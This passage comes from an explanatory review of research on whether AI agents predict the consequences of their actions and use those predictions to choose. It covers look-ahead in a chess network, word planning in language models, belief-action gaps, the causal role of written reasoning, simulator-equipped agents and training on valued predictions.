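Kulveit and colleagues had already replied in 2023, before the paper appeared in print. They saw the difference as one of degree, because a deployed model already acts on the world, for example when people carry out its plans or other software uses its output. They expected developers to feed those effects back into training by using published text from earlier models, learning from conversations with users, or updating a model continuously.

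A model would not necessarily learn what its actions do by training on its own output. Ortega and colleagues warn that if the output enters the training data as ordinary text, training on it only confirms the model's existing mistakes. For example, if a model writes a wrong menu that ends up on a thousand web pages, those pages look like a thousand reports of the real menu. The model would need to treat the wrong answer as its own action and learn what happened afterward.

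Since then, agent training has increasingly let models learn from the results of their own actions. In reinforcement learning with tools, the model issues a command, software runs it, and the result helps determine how the weights change. The model can try commands that nobody would have thought worth writing down, and it receives the actual error messages. An agent trained this way on the two boxes would find the frog half the time, so its experience would contradict the idea that choosing a box puts the prize there. This makes it much less accurate to describe current agents as passively trained, at least in software environments.

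The interactive stage of training doesn't settle the whole dispute. Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026) object that this stage usually comes late and is much shorter than the passive one, and that developers still supply the goals. In humans, language builds on earlier experience of acting, while most current robots' models build on language. But they concede that nobody knows whether passive training will run into fundamental limits, and that active and passive learners might arrive at similar representations of some things, such as space.

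What an agent can learn also depends on where its experience comes from. Li and colleagues' survey of text world models describes one project that collected 1.06 million trajectories from real websites. In another, Simia, a language model played the user, the agent and the environment, producing more than 90,000 transitions without access to a real environment. Simulated data like this may help a model apply what it already knows, but it can't reliably correct a mistake about what a command does, because a language model also made up the command's result.

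## Whether predicted effects guide the choice of action

An agent can act sensibly out of habit, so its behaviour alone doesn't show whether a prediction guided its choice. To find out, researchers have to change the prediction and see whether the choice changes too. They have done this most thoroughly in a chess-playing neural network, which is not a language model.

### Future moves inside a chess network

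Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines the network without the search. The network takes the current position as input, so it doesn't have to track the state, and it outputs a probability for each legal move. Like a language model, it is a transformer, but it processes the 64 squares of a board instead of the tokens of a text. It was trained to match the moves that a search favoured, so its training rewarded anticipating what a search would find.

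Jenner and colleagues selected 22,500 puzzles that this network solves but a weaker version does not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. Giving up the knight makes sense only because of the rook move, so a network that looks ahead should use information about h4 when it chooses the knight move.

The researchers tested this by activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another. For each puzzle, they changed the board slightly in a way that strongly affected Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then copied the activations for one square from the run on the changed board into the run on the original board. In the tenth layer, copying those for the square where the player's next move would land (h4 in the example) had an effect equivalent on average to lowering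 the probability of the right move from 50% to 13%. The most influential of the unrelated squares had an effect equivalent to lowering it from 50% to 37%.

They also found an attention head that often carries information from the square where the later move lands to the square where the immediate move lands. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting a single number in this head to zero had an effect at least as large as a fall from 50% to 18%. Other heads follow the way particular pieces move. When the researchers blocked the relevant piece's heads from passing on information from its future square, the effect was at least this large in 60% of the puzzles tested. This is close to evidence of action-conditioned prediction, because the network uses information about what a rook would do on a square where no rook yet stands.

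A probe could also identify the landing square of the player's move after next with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained network. The later paper *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (2026) reports a related result for an image generator trained to draw only its own next move. Probes could predict both the opponent's reply and the follow-up better from the network's activations than from a description of the board and the first move.

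The evidence that Leela looks ahead comes from unusually sharp positions. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original puzzles, the opponent replies on the square the player has just moved to, usually by capturing a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the remaining puzzles. Jenner and colleagues don't claim that the network looks ahead in every position, and simple rules may be enough to choose a move in many of them.

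### Alternative lines and discarded solutions

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) tested whether the chess network Leela looks ahead along more than one line of play, using 609 puzzles with alternative lines. Disrupting the squares that mattered for one line often led Leela to choose the other. Leela gives every legal move a score, and if each score depends on what would follow, the move with the best expected consequences gets the highest score without a separate step to compare the lines.

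Cruz also found information about moves up to the seventh, counting both players' moves, although probes detected the seventh poorly. How much a future move mattered depended strongly on the type of position. Probes could also detect the opponent's replies, but patching their squares had no significant direct effect when those squares were not shared with the other moves. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply is usually obvious in such puzzles. The causal evidence is therefore stronger for the player's own later moves than for the opponent's replies.

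The chess network Leela may not play the right move even when it finds that move by looking ahead. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela would choose if its computation stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer favoured the right move but the final output did not. About 87% of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and the network usually replaced the right move with a quiet one. It still showed signs of look-ahead in these puzzles. Probes identified the later move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles, and patching that move's square still affected the probability of the right move.

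The same network also estimates who will win from a given position. When the researchers had it evaluate the positions after the right move and after the move it had chosen, it gave the player a better chance after the right move in 97% of the discarded solutions, so it could evaluate the outcomes correctly and still choose the worse move.

Sandmann and colleagues attribute this to a learned preference for safe play in the last layers. When they edited the activations to reduce the weight on the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles whose solutions it had discarded. A similar edit on a general set of puzzles recovered 62.4% of the discarded solutions, but it also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. The edit therefore does more than recover solutions the network had already found, and some of the gain probably comes from bolder play, which suits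 puzzles with many sacrifices.

### Planning words and predicting an environment

Researchers have looked for something similar in language models, mostly by asking whether a model prepares a word before writing it. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count a model as planning only if it has an internal representation of a future word that causes it both to write that word and to choose earlier words that fit it. They don't count being able to decode a future word as enough, because a probe could predict later numbers in a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, although that model plans nothing. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) proposes a similar causal definition.

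Hanna and Ameisen's simplest test uses the opening "Someone who handles financial records is", which the model should continue with "an accountant". A model can more easily choose "an" over the more common "a" if it already represents the noun. In models from the Qwen-3 family, they found features, or recognisable patterns of activation, that represented "accountant" before the model wrote the article. Switching these features off made "an" less likely, and strengthening them where the model had failed made it more likely. Only models with at least 14 billion weights reliably produced "an" where it was needed.

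Longer plans are less common. An earlier study by Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, when completing a rhyming couplet about a carrot, activated a "rabbit" feature in advance and built the line towards that word. Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen-3 models often identified a rhyme ahead of time but seldom shaped the line around it. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) compared three families of open models. In the largest model of each family, probes could predict the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break. Replacing these activations with ones from a couplet with a different rhyme changed the rhyme up to 63% of the time in Gemma-3-27B and almost never in any other model, including a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. The other models drew the rhyme from the last word of the first line instead.

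How far ahead a model prepares also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that in small models trained on an artificial grammar, the computation before the first output mostly concerned the next few tokens, but in models trained to find paths, it also contained information about later steps.

All this is evidence about temporal depth in a limited sense, because the model's present output depends on something it will write later. But a planned word differs from a predicted effect, because whether "rabbit" ends the line depends only on what the model goes on to write, and an effect such as a door opening depends on something outside the text, such as the lock. A model can plan a whole couplet without predicting how anything outside the text would respond or representing what would have followed from another word.

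Chess language models that write out possible lines of play come closer to predicting an environment. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models with 5 million to 1 billion weights on records of human games. They then taught the models to write several continuations of a puzzle, including the opponent's replies, before committing to a solution, and rewarded them for solving the puzzle completely. Before the reward stage, the larger models were more likely to solve a puzzle at least once in 16 attempts if they had learned to write these lines than if they had learned only the answers. This doesn't show that the models compared the lines they wrote. Writing them may also have made the attempts more varied, so that some happened to be right.

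### Measuring the gap between belief and action

An agent may choose badly because it misunderstands the situation or because it fails to use what it understands. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, tried to separate these failures in gpt-oss-20b, an open language model from OpenAI. The model moved through a small grid by choosing left, right, up or down. It had to fetch a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. Each prompt showed the whole grid and whether the model had the key, so no state was hidden. The main analysis covers 3,194 decisions.

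The researchers used probes to estimate where the model represented itself as being, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. They then inferred how much the model valued each state from the moves it made. If g is this inferred value, the belief-action gap for a chosen action a is

$$R = \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[g(T(s,a'))\big] - \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[g(T(s,a))\big]$$

where the averages use the probabilities that the probes assign to the possible states. Suppose an agent is beside a key and can go only right or up, and that the probes are 80% sure it is to the left of the key and 20% sure it is below it:

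| Possible position | Probability | Value after going right | Value after going up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left of the key | 0.8 | 3 | 1 |
| Below the key | 0.2 | 1 | 3 |
| Average | | 2.6 | 1.4 |

Going right has the higher average value, 2.6 compared with 1.4 for going up. If the agent goes right, the gap is zero even if it turns out to be below the key, because going right was the better choice given the decoded belief. If it goes up, the gap is 2.6 − 1.4 = 1.2. A separate quantity measures what the agent would gain by knowing its position. It could then always reach a state worth 3, so the gain is 3 − 2.6 = 0.4.

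The average gap was 0.467 when the model had to answer at once and 0.268 when it reasoned in writing first. The decoded beliefs became less precise during the reasoning. A probe identified the agent's exact position in 34.8% of new states before reasoning and in 13.1% afterwards. Okcu and colleagues conclude that the model's choices improved for some reason other than a sharper estimate of the state. This is plausible, but the drop in probe accuracy doesn't show that the model had lost track of the agent. The grid was still in the prompt, and by the end of its reasoning the model may not have needed to keep the position in the last few activations.

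The size of the fall is also uncertain. Okcu and colleagues inferred the values separately for choices made before and after reasoning, and these values predicted only 29.2% of new choices before reasoning and 45.2% after it. Random guessing among four moves would give 25%. Choices that the inferred values fail to explain tend to show up as gaps, so part of the fall may reflect a better fit rather than better use of beliefs. The formula also uses the grid's true transition function, so a model that represented its position correctly but mispredicted the effects of its moves could also have a large gap.

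In three decisions, the model moved towards a blocked cell even though it correctly answered, when asked separately, that this direction was blocked. These cases come from a small set of failures that the researchers selected, so they show that such mistakes happen but not how often. The model may also have worked out that the direction was blocked only when asked.

Changes of preference during reasoning provide more cases and support the same conclusion. The researchers interrupted the model's reasoning at many points and made it choose a move. Its preferred move changed 682 times, but the accuracy of its answers about the current situation changed in only 14 of those cases. In 66 of the 161 switches from a best move to a worse one, all six of those answers stayed correct.

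### Whether written reasoning produces the choice

Written reasoning can contain accurate predictions without determining the model's choice of action. Training a model to predict the next observation, as in *Qwen-AgentWorld*, may make these predictions more accurate, but accuracy doesn't show that an agent would have acted differently if it had predicted something else. *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) distinguishes three possibilities. The reasoning may perform computation needed for the next action, leave notes for later, or describe a decision the model reached in some other way.

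Okcu and colleagues tested whether the written reasoning influences the model's choice of move by giving the model the prompt for one decision and the beginning of its reasoning from another. On average, the model gave a probability of 60–67% to the move from the transplanted reasoning and 13–17% to the move that belonged to the prompt. This held even when they transplanted only the first tenth of the reasoning. In another test, they added a sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct. The model almost always switched to that move when it had been undecided, and it switched in 62.5% of cases when it had given the move it originally chose a probability of at least 95%.

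Editing activations had much less effect. Okcu and colleagues edited the activations at the last 12 tokens of reasoning, from which a probe could estimate how settled the model's decision was. Adding a direction associated with another move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, no more often than a random direction did. Replacing all the activations in this window with those from another decision produced that decision's move in at most 20.8% of cases. The researchers acknowledge that the failure of these edits doesn't show that the model ignores the information. The earlier reasoning was unchanged, and the model could still use it when choosing a move.

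The transplants show that the text influences the choice, but not which part of it does, which could be a description of the situation, a prediction or a recommendation. The file-system task that Mouseli and Moayedi used isolates the description better. An agent has to move unlocked files to an archive and leave locked ones alone. Occasionally, a background program changes a file's lock status and reports which file it changed, but not whether that file is now locked. The agent can work out the new status from the history in its prompt.

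Without reasoning, 22.8% of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file broke the task's rule. With reasoning, the rate was between 1.4% and 2.3%. Replacing the reasoning with dots didn't produce the same improvement, so the extra tokens alone don't explain it. Providing an accurate table of every file's state didn't produce it either. A model given the correct state may therefore still fail to act on it, even in a task with a simple rule.

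Mouseli and Moayedi also gave the agent reasoning written for another history, which differed from its own only in the state of one lock. The agent acted on that reasoning even though its own history contradicted it, which is good evidence that the lock state written in the reasoning guides the action. They found that the agent's answer about a lock and its choice of command depended on different parts of the prompt, so asking a model what it knows is an unreliable way to find out what it uses when it acts. This is also a reason for caution about the separate questions in the grid experiment.

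Some of the reasoning nevertheless seems to come after the decision. In the grid world, the model's preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through its reasoning. When the text contained a clear commitment to a move, the preference had nearly always settled before that commitment, by a median of 523 tokens. But the added sentences could still change an early preference, so the later text might keep a choice in place by not contradicting it.

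To isolate the role of predictions, researchers could change one predicted outcome and leave everything else unchanged. For example, they could replace "if I go up, I will hit a wall" with "if I go up, I will reach the key" and cut the text off before any recommendation. If the model then chose "up" more often, and similar edits had the same effect for other moves, its written predictions would be guiding its choice.

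### Changing the fact that should decide

Jia (2026), in *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents*, runs a related test by varying the prompt. An agent shows causal state binding if its action changes when a decisive fact in the prompt changes, but not when only irrelevant details change. The model chooses one of six codes, which stand for actions such as choosing option A, vetoing or deferring, and a program compares the code with an answer fixed in advance.

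Qwen2.5-32B chose correctly 99.8% of the time when the prompt contained the decisive fact and 3.7% of the time when Jia removed only that fact. In a smaller experiment, two other models were always right when they received only the decisive field, but the field contained the code for the correct action. The models could follow the code without predicting what any action would do. GPT-5.4 mini also followed such a field 95.8% of the time when the field came from an unrelated event. These results show that the supplied text strongly controls the action, but they provide little evidence about whether the model considers consequences.

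The measure may still be useful for judging agents. Jia gave six language models 300 software problems and asked which files needed changing. A statistical model then predicted whether the agent would find the right file, using information such as the agent's confidence and its consistency across attempts. The probability that a randomly chosen success would score higher than a randomly chosen failure rose from 0.873 to 0.935 when Jia added the binding measure. Jia stresses that "causal" here refers to the controlled changes in the prompt and doesn't identify any mechanism inside the language model.

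### Agents with a perfect simulator

A poor decision may result from poor predictions or from failing to use good ones. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) ruled out poor predictions as a cause by giving agents a copy of the environment in which they could try an action before taking it. The agents were nine models that accept images and text. Their tasks were to cross a frozen lake, navigate through rooms, handle objects with a robot arm and push boxes to their goals. The table shows, for five of the models, the share of tasks in which they used the copy at least once and their average success.

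| Model | Used the simulator | Success without access | Success with access |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% |
| GPT-5 mini | 61% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | nearly 100% | 35% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 22% | 37% | 33% |

Most models did slightly worse with access to perfect predictions. But GPT-5 gained most on the frozen lake, where its success rose from 77% to 89%. Requiring the models to simulate actions before taking them lowered their average success further.

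Qian and colleagues report that the agents often repeated the same simulations, planned too much or misread the results. They also tended to simulate one action to confirm it instead of simulating several and comparing the outcomes. Both Friston and Corcoran and colleagues require this comparison, but the agents often skipped it even when they didn't have to compute the predictions themselves.

The experiment may exaggerate the problem. In the published procedure, each simulated action uses up one of a limited number of steps, leaving fewer for reaching the goal. Success fell as the number of simulations rose, but agents may have simulated more in the harder tasks. The models are no longer current, and some of their mistakes may come from poor vision. The results still show that supplying correct predictions isn't enough to make an agent choose well.

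### Comparisons made by another program

In their survey of text world models, Li and colleagues describe methods in which a model predicts the results of several actions and a separate search procedure compares those predictions to select an action. When these methods work, they show that the model can predict the effects of actions, but not that the model itself compares them.

The same caution applies to *WMLLM* (Li, Ran and colleagues, 2026), which used a language model to design molecules. The model has to predict each molecule's properties before a separate program measures them, and training rewards accurate predictions. The system found better molecules than six other methods within the same number of evaluations. But an evolutionary procedure outside the model selects which molecules to keep based on their measured properties, not the predicted ones.

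### Training on valued predictions

Models can also be trained on comparisons made outside them. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, trained agents built on Qwen3-4B in the household and science games ALFWorld and SciWorld. These agents normally receive a reward only at the end. If an agent has to clean a plate and put it in a cabinet but skips the cleaning, the reward indicates that it failed but not which step was wrong.

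The method uses three separately trained versions of the language model. The policy proposes several actions, the world model predicts the next observation after each one, and the critic estimates the chance of eventual success from each prediction. The policy then becomes more likely to choose actions that are predicted to lead to better situations than the alternatives. The agent therefore also learns from the predicted outcomes of actions it doesn't carry out.

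Gao and colleagues first tested the parts in ALFWorld without changing the policy. At each step the policy proposed four actions. When it carried out the most common proposal, it succeeded in 56.9% of games. Success rose to 66.4% when a program chose the action with the best result predicted by the world model, and to 70.4% when the program used the true results. The predictions therefore gave most of the improvement that true results gave, although the world model was right only 26% of the time when an action revealed new objects. When the outcome followed from what the agent had already seen, the model was almost always exactly right.

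They then trained the policy to prefer the actions that this comparison favoured and tested it alone. Its success rate rose from 57.1% to 65.3%. Training it on the most common proposals instead left it at 56.9%, so the benefit came from the predictions and the values assigned to them, not just from more training.

With a similar amount of real experience, the full method had a success rate of 87.5% in ALFWorld and 52.9% in SciWorld, compared with 63.5% and 39.3% for ordinary reinforcement learning. Some other improved training methods did equally well in ALFWorld, so valued predictions aren't the only way to get such a gain there. In SciWorld, the full method was 6.5 percentage points better than the best of these other methods.

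The finished agent uses only the policy. It more often completes the necessary preparations, such as cleaning the plate, but this may be a habit learned from the results of past comparisons. Leela's network also learned from comparisons made by another program, and some of the look-ahead developed inside the network. Patching the activations that represent the dirty plate or the cabinet, as Jenner and colleagues did with future squares, could show whether look-ahead has also developed inside this agent.
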